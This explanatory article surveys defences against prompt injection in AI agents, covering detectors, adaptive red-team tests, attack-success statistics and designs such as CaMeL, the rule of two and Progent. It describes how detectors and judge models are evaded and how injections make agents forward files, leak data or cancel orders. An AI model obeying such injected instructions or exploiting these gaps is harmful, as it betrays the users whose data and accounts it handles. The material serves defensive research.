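Moving the same instruction between roles would be a better test than adding more attacks. GPT-5-Mini-R should comply if the system message lifts a restriction, but refuse if the user's message tries to lift it. Testers could also put the main instruction after a long introduction, to see whether the model still gives it priority when it isn't at the start of the prompt. For prompt injection, they could repeat Edelman and colleagues' comparison, in which GPT-5.4 obeyed the same requests almost equally often whether they came from the user or a tool.

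## Detecting injected instructions before the model acts

Input separation and hierarchy training change how a model treats an injected instruction. A detector is meant to find the instruction before an agent acts, so that the software can block the text, remove the passage or consult a person. The three kinds of detector differ in what they examine and how.

### Classifiers, judges and internal monitors

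A text classifier is a small model trained on examples of injected and harmless text. It scores how closely each document resembles an injection, and the software flags documents that score above a chosen threshold. Meta's Prompt Guard and Protect AI's detector work this way. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, timed both at about 15 milliseconds per text. A classifier runs without access to the protected model, so the same one can serve any application.

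A developer can also ask a language model to judge whether a document contains an injection. This is slower. GPT-4o took about 8 seconds per text in the same test. In a variant called known-answer detection, the developer tells a language model to repeat a secret key and then adds the untrusted text. If the key is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed something in the text instead. Qin, Zhu and colleagues found in *BASIS* (2026) that this works only with a model that is easy to hijack. Gemma 2 2B often left out the key, which gave the method an AUC of 0.98. Qwen3-8B repeated the key even when the text contained an injection, so the method did no better than chance.

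An internal monitor uses attention weights or hidden states from the protected model. The model computes these anyway, so monitoring adds little computation. Like the role probes, the monitor requires access to the model's internals.

### Attention Tracker's focus score

Attention Tracker, the detector that Hung and colleagues built on the distraction effect, flags an input when certain attention heads give too little weight to the original instruction. The researchers compared each head's Attn(I), its total weight on the instruction, on clean and attacked inputs, and kept a head only if

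(clean mean − 4 × clean SD) − (attacked mean + 4 × attacked SD) > 0

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely a head's values spread around their mean. Suppose a head averages 0.60 on clean inputs with an SD of 0.03, and 0.30 on attacked inputs with an SD of 0.04 (these numbers are invented). The result is 0.48 − 0.46 = 0.02, so the head stays. A head with the same means but an SD of 0.05 on both kinds of input gets 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 and drops out, because its values vary too much to separate the two groups reliably.

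The focus score of a new input is the average Attn(I) over the chosen heads. Suppose three heads place weights of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.63 on the instruction when the lighthouse page is clean, and 0.35, 0.25 and 0.30 when it contains the poem request and a trigger. The focus scores are 0.60 and 0.30, so a threshold of 0.45 would flag only the second version. A higher threshold would catch subtler attacks but also flag more clean pages.

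On Llama 3, averaging over every head gave an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.99 for the chosen 0.3% of heads. A stricter rule using five standard deviations kept too few heads, and the AUC fell to 0.87.

Hung and colleagues tested the detector on Qwen2, Phi-3, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, using the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark and a collection of injections from the company deepset. It reached an AUC of at least 0.97 with every model on both datasets, and beat the best earlier detector by up to 3.1% on the benchmark and 10.0% on the deepset collection. Neither text classifier did well on both datasets. Protect AI's scored 0.69 on the benchmark and 0.90 on the deepset collection, while Prompt Guard scored 0.97 and 0.75.

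Those tests used single prompts, not agents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested the same five models on AgentDojo tasks in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* and found that detection was close to chance for most of them. They blame the long, structured outputs that tools return. In the earlier attention example, the instruction contributed 6 to a total of 10, and the clean page contributed 3. If a longer clean page contributed 13, the instruction's weight would drop to 6 / 20 = 0.30, as low as during the attack. Hung and colleagues had found that length made little difference, but they hadn't tested tool outputs like these.

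Kawasaki and Lee also tried giving each head its own learned weight instead of averaging them equally. This improved detection on agent benchmarks when the training data came from the same setting, but a detector trained elsewhere still did poorly on AgentDojo. Their AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, which is enough to show a large failure but too few to show small differences between methods.

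### Presence and likely success

Even a detector that finds every injection can make an application less useful. If the model would have ignored the poem request and written a good summary, blocking the lighthouse page deprives the user of the summary and prevents no harm. Anyone who wanted to keep AI systems from processing a page could plant a weak injection there to get the page blocked.

BASIS, which Qin and colleagues published in August 2026, therefore asks whether an injection is present and whether the model is likely to follow it. For each attention head, it computes

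ρ = weight on the instruction / (weight on the instruction + weight on the data)

and feeds these ratios to two linear probes. The presence probe learns from clean and attacked inputs. The success probe learns only from attacked inputs, labelled by whether the model obeyed the injection. The software rejects an input only if both probes exceed their thresholds. With both thresholds at 0.5, an input scoring 0.99 for presence and 0.10 for success would pass, while one scoring 0.99 and 0.80 would not.

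The researchers had Qwen3-8B judge the sentiment of texts under six versions of the developer's instructions, with 500 attacks on each version. The model ignored 322 attacks under the most basic instructions and all 500 under each of the two most protective versions. The other detectors still rejected 86% to 100% of the inputs whose injections the model would have ignored. BASIS rejected 0% to 12.4% of them, depending on the instructions.

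Successful attacks that got past BASIS made up at most 3.8% of all attempts, but those attempts include attacks that would have failed anyway. With the third version of the instructions, only 43 attacks succeeded against the model, and the published rates imply that BASIS missed 9 of them, or 21%. Across six models and four text tasks, BASIS caught 93.2% of successful attacks and needlessly rejected 18.4% of unsuccessful ones. Needless rejections were most common in translation, at 30.7%. None of the tasks involved an agent, which could send money or delete a file after one missed attack. In the hardest adaptive test, 24% of attacks succeeded against the model and got past BASIS.

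The presence score was much worse than the two-probe design at telling successful attacks from failed ones, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.95. On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 attention heads per task and the success probe used 100 to 300, with little overlap. This agrees with the attention experiments on agents, in which attention to a payload wasn't enough to make the model obey it.

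Developers can also use the success probe before release to compare versions of their instructions. Across 144 combinations of model, task and instructions, the probe's average predicted success gave almost exactly the same ranking as the real attack success rate. Repeating the task after the data and adding an explicit safety rule lowered the real attack success rate by 30 to 70 percentage points in most cases.

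### Innocent text that looks like an attack

A classifier trained on injections can learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of attack. In an example from Li and Liu, Protect AI's classifier flagged a harmless question about whether a programmer can ignore a warning in some code, and it put most of its attention on "ignore".

To measure such mistakes, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They first looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in known injections than in ordinary requests. GPT-4o mini and three human reviewers removed words with no real link to attacks. GPT-4o mini then wrote 339 harmless texts, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and the researchers checked the texts by hand. Li and Liu call these words "trigger words", although the texts in NotInject contain no injected instructions.

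| Detector | NotInject texts passed | Other harmless texts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Llama Guard 3 rarely raised an alarm, so it passed most harmless texts but also missed most attacks. Prompt Guard, by contrast, flagged 99% of the harmless texts in NotInject.

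PIGuard, first called InjecGuard, is Li and Liu's own classifier. After training it on about 77,000 texts, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The retrained classifier let through 87.3% of NotInject texts, up from 64.3%, and caught slightly more attacks.

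The published version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports a 30.4% improvement over the best existing model. This appears to be a relative gain, since the preprint's similar figure of 30.8% corresponds to a rise in average accuracy from 63.8% to 83.5%, or about 20 points. PIGuard's result on NotInject may also be inflated, because GPT-4o mini wrote both the test texts and the extra training texts from the same prompt. The classifier improved on harmless texts from other sources too, but by only about 4 points.

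Internal monitors can learn misleading cues too. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested linear probes on the hidden states of six open models running AgentDojo tasks. In the usual evaluation, seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text length were enough for an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, without the hidden states. They then compared each attack with the same point in an identical task without the injection. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these clean cases. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like the attack.

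Adding such harmless cases to the training data cut those rates to 17% and 11%. In applications not included in its training data, the new probe still raised few false alarms, but it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

Contracts are hard for almost any detector because they are full of clauses that set aside other clauses, much as an override phrase sets aside the user's task. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven detectors on contracts with injected instructions and judged none of them usable. Some flagged nearly everything and others almost nothing, and none beat a simple list of word patterns on every measure. The score a detector gave a contract after an injection depended strongly on the score it gave before.

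Whether a detector should flag an input can also depend on which agent receives it. Copty and colleagues point out that a security agent may have good reason to analyse an injected payload, while a travel agent has no reason to follow one. They gave a detector a profile of each agent's purpose and limits and asked it to sort requests into legitimate, out of scope, abusive and malicious. Its score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged 79% across the four classes, compared with 45% when it had only the agent's raw configuration.

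### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 document in 1,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. Among 100,000 documents, 100 contain injections, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

In a test set where half the documents contained injections, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The share is much lower in the first case because clean documents are so common that false alarms outnumber correct ones, even at a small error rate. Catching every injection in that case would raise the share of correct alarms to only 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

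Injections are much rarer on the public web. Khodayari and colleagues found them in about 8 of every million pages in Common Crawl. At that rate, only about 1 alarm in 1,300 would be correct. An email assistant under deliberate attack would see a higher proportion of injections, so the same threshold won't suit both email and the public web.

Developers can reduce false alarms by using a fast detector as a first filter and sending only the documents it flags to a slower judge. In the first example, the judge would examine 1,094 documents instead of 100,000. If it caught 95% of the injections among them and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean documents, about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but the judge may well wrongly flag the same clean documents as the filter. Injections that the filter misses also never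 reach the judge.

Kale and Vishwanath designed their probe as such a filter. When its threshold was set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, it caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. But developers choosing a ready-made classifier may not find a false alarm rate they can trust. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) notes that the makers of several detectors report results on private test sets, which outsiders can't check.

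### Unfamiliar wording and judges that obey

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that classifiers detect reworded attacks better than lists of fixed phrases do, but also flag legitimate questions about prompt injection. Classifiers learn whatever distinguishes attacks from harmless text in their training data. If most of those attacks contain override phrases and blunt commands, a classifier may miss a polite injected request that fits the user's task, or any of the many odd strings that automatic search can produce.

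*WebAgentGuard* (2026) found that Prompt Guard 2, the successor to Meta's original classifier, caught only 2% of attacks that used pop-ups on websites. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors on indirect injections meant to hijack the model's task. Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.62. Protect AI's classifier had an AUC of 0.42, which means it tended to rate attacks as safer than harmless text. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model used as a judge, reached 0.91 on the same attacks.

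The judge could recognise less familiar attacks because it can follow the meaning of a text, but this also makes it vulnerable to instructions in that text. When the tester added an instruction aimed at the judge, the judge missed 31 attacks that it had caught before. With the same addition, the two classifiers caught 108 and 104 attacks that they had previously missed, because the instruction added more of the wording they associate with attacks.

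Choudhary et al. (2025) found in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that when a detector relies on a language model's reply, the text it inspects can mislead it. Removing the detector's access to tools would limit the damage it could do, but if it wrongly labeled the text safe, the injection would still reach an agent that has tools.

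## Testing defences against adapting attackers, and limiting the damage

Most of the low attack success rates that developers report come from tests on fixed lists of attacks. These tests measure how well a defence handles existing attacks, often written for other models, but a real attacker whose first trigger fails can write another. Adaptive tests account for this by letting the attacker study the defence and change the attack in response.

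The two kinds of test measure different things:

fixed-list result = average of P(model carries out payload | trigger) over the triggers on the list

adaptive result = highest P(model carries out payload | trigger) over all the triggers the attacker can find

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark contains 20 triggers and each makes an email agent forward a private file in 40% of runs. The developer trains the agent on those 20, and the attacks' success rate on the benchmark falls to 1%. An attacker who finds a differently worded trigger that still works 40% of the time is no worse off than before. A developer can also fit a defence to a public benchmark unintentionally, by picking whichever version scores best on it.

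### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, using attacks adapted to the defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table shows results for three of the injection defences on AgentDojo.

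| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Repeating the user's task after the data | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

StruQ failed in every case tested. Adapted attacks got past three detectors, Prompt Guard, Protect AI's classifier and Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful triggers didn't look harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many harmless texts.

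Adaptation explains only part of the rise from 2% to 96%. The attackers also had large computing budgets and could try many versions of an attack on the same case, so a single email would not succeed 96% of the time. They could also see the detectors' confidence scores, which outsiders usually can't. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions to test whether each defence could be broken at all, and they didn't measure how much effort it would take.

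Attacks on the defence MELON partly show how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works and how much from persistence. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. Automatic search succeeded against it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with that knowledge, so most of the success in this case came from searching.

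People did better than automatic search in an online competition with more than 500 participants. At least one participant succeeded in each case in a selected set of scenarios and defences, whereas automatic search succeeded in 69% of them. Other audits in 2025, which Narisetty and colleagues summarise, also found that defences with good published results often failed once attackers adapted.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is secure. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the injections that researchers have found on the public web are unsophisticated.

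They also point to research on image classifiers, where training made the classifiers robust only when the attacks kept improving during training, and only against the kinds of attack used. IH-Challenge follows this approach, and so does GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI trains alongside the models it attacks. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that it hadn't trained on. Human testers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder. Nasr and colleagues found that humans did better than automated attacks, but the humans' 100% success rate pooled the efforts of hundreds of people, so the two comparisons may not count success in the same way.

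After practising in simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of an item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

An early version of GPT-Red found a trigger based on invented reasoning that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, although such triggers had rarely worked in the 2026 public competition. The models and conditions differed, but a category's average success rate is evidently a poor predictor of how well its best trigger works. After OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, this trigger's success rate fell below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

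### What repeated attempts add

An attacker can also simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 3% chance per attempt and 50 attempts, this gives

1 − 0.97^50 = 1 − 0.218 ≈ 78%

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The last column shows the formula's predictions based on the first row.

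| Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The gap probably exists because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attacker has a 6% chance of success per attempt in half of an agent's tasks and no chance in the other half. The average is still 3%, but an attacker who makes 50 attempts at each task succeeds at least once in only about 48% of them, because repeated attempts never work in the safe half.

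Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, which would raise the figure above 78%. A defender can lower it by suspending an account after several suspicious messages.

If an injection works on 0.2% of recipients, an attacker who sends it to 10,000 people will succeed 20 times on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. A success rate too low to be useful against one company can therefore still make a mass mailing worthwhile.

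The agent's environment affects an attack's chance of success as much as the number of attempts does. The technology news site VentureBeat compared two of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

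### What developers publish about newer models

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

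The benchmark comes from an outside firm, but Anthropic published the comparison between its own model and its competitors' models. The number of attempts doesn't show whether attackers revised their text after seeing how Opus 5 responded. If they replayed attacks written for other models, the 2.0% would be a result against a fixed list of attacks, with more than one try allowed.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios on Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what users encounter, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. With thinking switched on, attacks on the earlier Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without extra safeguards in the browser and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5%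 of the time before safeguards engaged*. A company that uses such a model without the safeguards can't rely on the lower figure.

OpenAI reports robustness, so higher scores are better. Its card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers the models behind ChatGPT's paid and free plans. According to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on a test of the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% on indirect injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes the first test as a measure of direct injection. GPT-6 Luna scored 99.79% and 95.80% on the same tests.

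GPT-6 Sol's scores mean that the defence failed in 0.01% and 2.87% of cases. The second figure is close to the 3% in the earlier example, but the Chinese report doesn't give the number of attempts, so the formula can't be used to calculate the risk over 50 tries. The report also mentions no outside check. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November.

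OpenAI used GPT-Red's methods for these tests. GPT-Red can adapt, because it sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train the models it releases, so those models have already been trained against the attacker used to test them. A model could learn one attacker's patterns, much as it could learn a list of triggers. Testing it against attackers that weren't used in its training would show whether that has happened.

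TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an August update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate at about 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. Anthropic's 20.0% figure isn't directly comparable, because it allows 15 attempts and comes from a different benchmark. At a 3.77% success rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time. The 20.0% therefore neither contradicts nor confirms OpenAI's figures.

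Willison describes a more encouraging case, in which people tried 6,000 times to get an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to leak a secret and failed every time. He agrees that training has made injection much harder, but still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. OpenAI has said that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If so, developers have to plan for attacks that succeed.

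### A plan that the email can't change

One response is to limit what the agent can do after it has obeyed an injection. Narisetty and colleagues review several designs in which ordinary software, rather than the model, decides which actions to allow. They compare that software to a reference monitor, a 1970s idea for a component that checks every action against a policy, resists tampering and is small enough for people to verify. Because the monitor checks only the action, its decision doesn't depend on how persuasive the trigger was.

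CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is one such design. Suppose a user tells an email agent, "Send the budget file to the address in Priya's latest email." An ordinary agent would read the email and then decide what to do next, which gives a payload in the email a chance to change the decision. In CaMeL, a language model that sees only the user's request first writes the whole plan as a short program:

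1. Find Priya's latest email.
2. Extract an email address from it.
3. Open the budget file.
4. Send the file to that address.

A second language model with no tools reads the email for step 2 and returns an address. Willison had earlier proposed a similar division between two models. CaMeL adds an interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out the steps and tracks the data.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages, the second model may obey it. But that model can't send anything, and the plan has no step for forwarding those messages. The instruction can't add one, because the first model wrote the plan without seeing the email.

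An attacker who controls the email can still influence the address. CaMeL therefore gives each piece of data a capability, which records where the data came from and who may read it. The budget file's capability might allow only the finance team to read it. Before step 4, the interpreter checks whether the extracted address belongs to an allowed reader. Priya's work address passes, but if the attacker has substituted their own, the software stops or asks the user to approve the transfer.

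These checks make an agent somewhat less useful. Under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. None of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. Its developers measured all this with a fixed set of attacks.

### The rule of two

A simpler precaution needs no special interpreter. Under the rule of two, which Meta proposed for agents in 2025, an agent working without human approval should combine at most two of these properties:

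- It reads untrusted text.
- It has access to sensitive data or systems.
- It can act on the outside world, for example by sending a message.

Sending the budget file requires all three properties. The user could remove the first by typing Priya's address, so that the agent never reads her email, or the third by having the agent prepare a draft and checking the address before pressing "send". Removing the second is harder, because the inbox is sensitive. Any agent that reads a whole inbox already has two of the properties, so it can't also be allowed to send anything without approval.

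Cross describes a flaw called EchoLeak, in which an email with hidden text could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential data without the user clicking anything. The flaw shows the danger of combining three capabilities: Copilot could read email from strangers, access company documents and send data out.

The rule resembles Biba's integrity model from 1977, in which a program that reads less trustworthy data can no longer change more trustworthy data. CaMeL applies a finer version by tracking individual pieces of data. It can send the budget to Priya automatically and stop only when the recipient lacks permission, whereas the rule of two would require approval every time.

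An agent that satisfies the rule can still do harm. One that reads web pages and posts to a public account has only two of the properties, but an injection could make it post the attacker's links. Human approval can also fail, because someone who approves 50 emails a day may stop reading them, and an attacker can word a request so that it looks routine.

### Testing the software that checks the actions

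Researchers have mostly tested defences that act outside the model against the same fixed lists of attacks that made other defences look strong. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test on one of these defences, Progent. Progent checks each tool call against rules that limit which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. A language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them as the task proceeds. The adapted attack targeted this model because the rest of Progent is ordinary software that persuasive wording can't influence.

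The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and attempted eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications. The figures are averages over three runs.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success: messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success: office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success: average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
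| User tasks completed: average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

No attack succeeded on the office tasks even without Progent, so those tasks can't show whether it works. Without them, the average success rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

The researchers suspect that their new wording also made the agent less inclined to obey, so the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% does not show resistance to adaptation. A real attacker would keep whichever version worked better in each application, which gives 3.7% for banking, 10.8% for messaging and an average of 4.8% over all three. That average is still far below 25.8%, but it comes from only two attacks. Nobody used automatic search with access to the model's weights, or tried to reach the attacker's goal through actions that the rules already allowed.

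With Progent, this agent also completed about 40% fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Under the standard attack, task completion stayed at 31.9% in banking but fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in messaging. Some of this may be due to the small Qwen model, which both ran the agent and wrote the rules. Progent's developers had used GPT-4o, and reported that their own adapted attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

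The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same cases, so they don't show how Progent would do on other tasks. The study is preliminary and not peer-reviewed, and its authors work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle. They say their results are consistent with these defences being harder to break but don't establish that they are. They also cite AgentDyn, which tested Progent and CaMeL on more open-ended tasks and found problems with setting the rules and with blocking legitimate actions.

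### Harm through permitted actions

Even a monitor that works perfectly will allow permitted actions that are based on false data. In the budget example, an attacker could replace Priya's address with another finance team member's. That person is allowed to read the file, so the check passes and the file goes to the wrong person.

The problem is harder when the agent's actions have to depend on untrusted text. A user might ask an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, in which case the sender legitimately controls the time and place. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the account number comes from the invoice. CaMeL can ask the user to confirm, but a forged invoice's account number may look as normal as a genuine one. Comparing it with an account the company has paid before would help, because the attacker can't change those records by sending an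 email. Narisetty and colleagues know of no principled way to tell which tasks of this kind can be made secure.

Monitors also don't protect the text of the reply. If the user asks for a summary of the lighthouse page, the model is permitted to show the user text, so the injected request could still make it return a poem or a summary containing a false claim. CaMeL's developers state that the design is not meant to prevent this kind of harm.

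Information can leak without a forbidden transfer, for example when an outsider can infer a private fact from whether the agent completed a step. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system. Checking for every indirect leak would make the monitor larger and harder to verify.

The labels on the data have to be right as well. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, including anything pasted into it. FIDES, which also labels data by source, treats text that someone forgot to label as trusted. Messages from other agents need labels too. Cross reports that, in simulated environments, OpenAI's testers found payloads that made an agent copy the injection into its emails, files and Slack posts, where other agents could read it.

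The software around the model can have ordinary bugs too. In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, that let an injection trigger unauthorised code. The flaws were in how the framework connected the model's output to its tools, so switching to a model with a better robustness score would not have fixed them.
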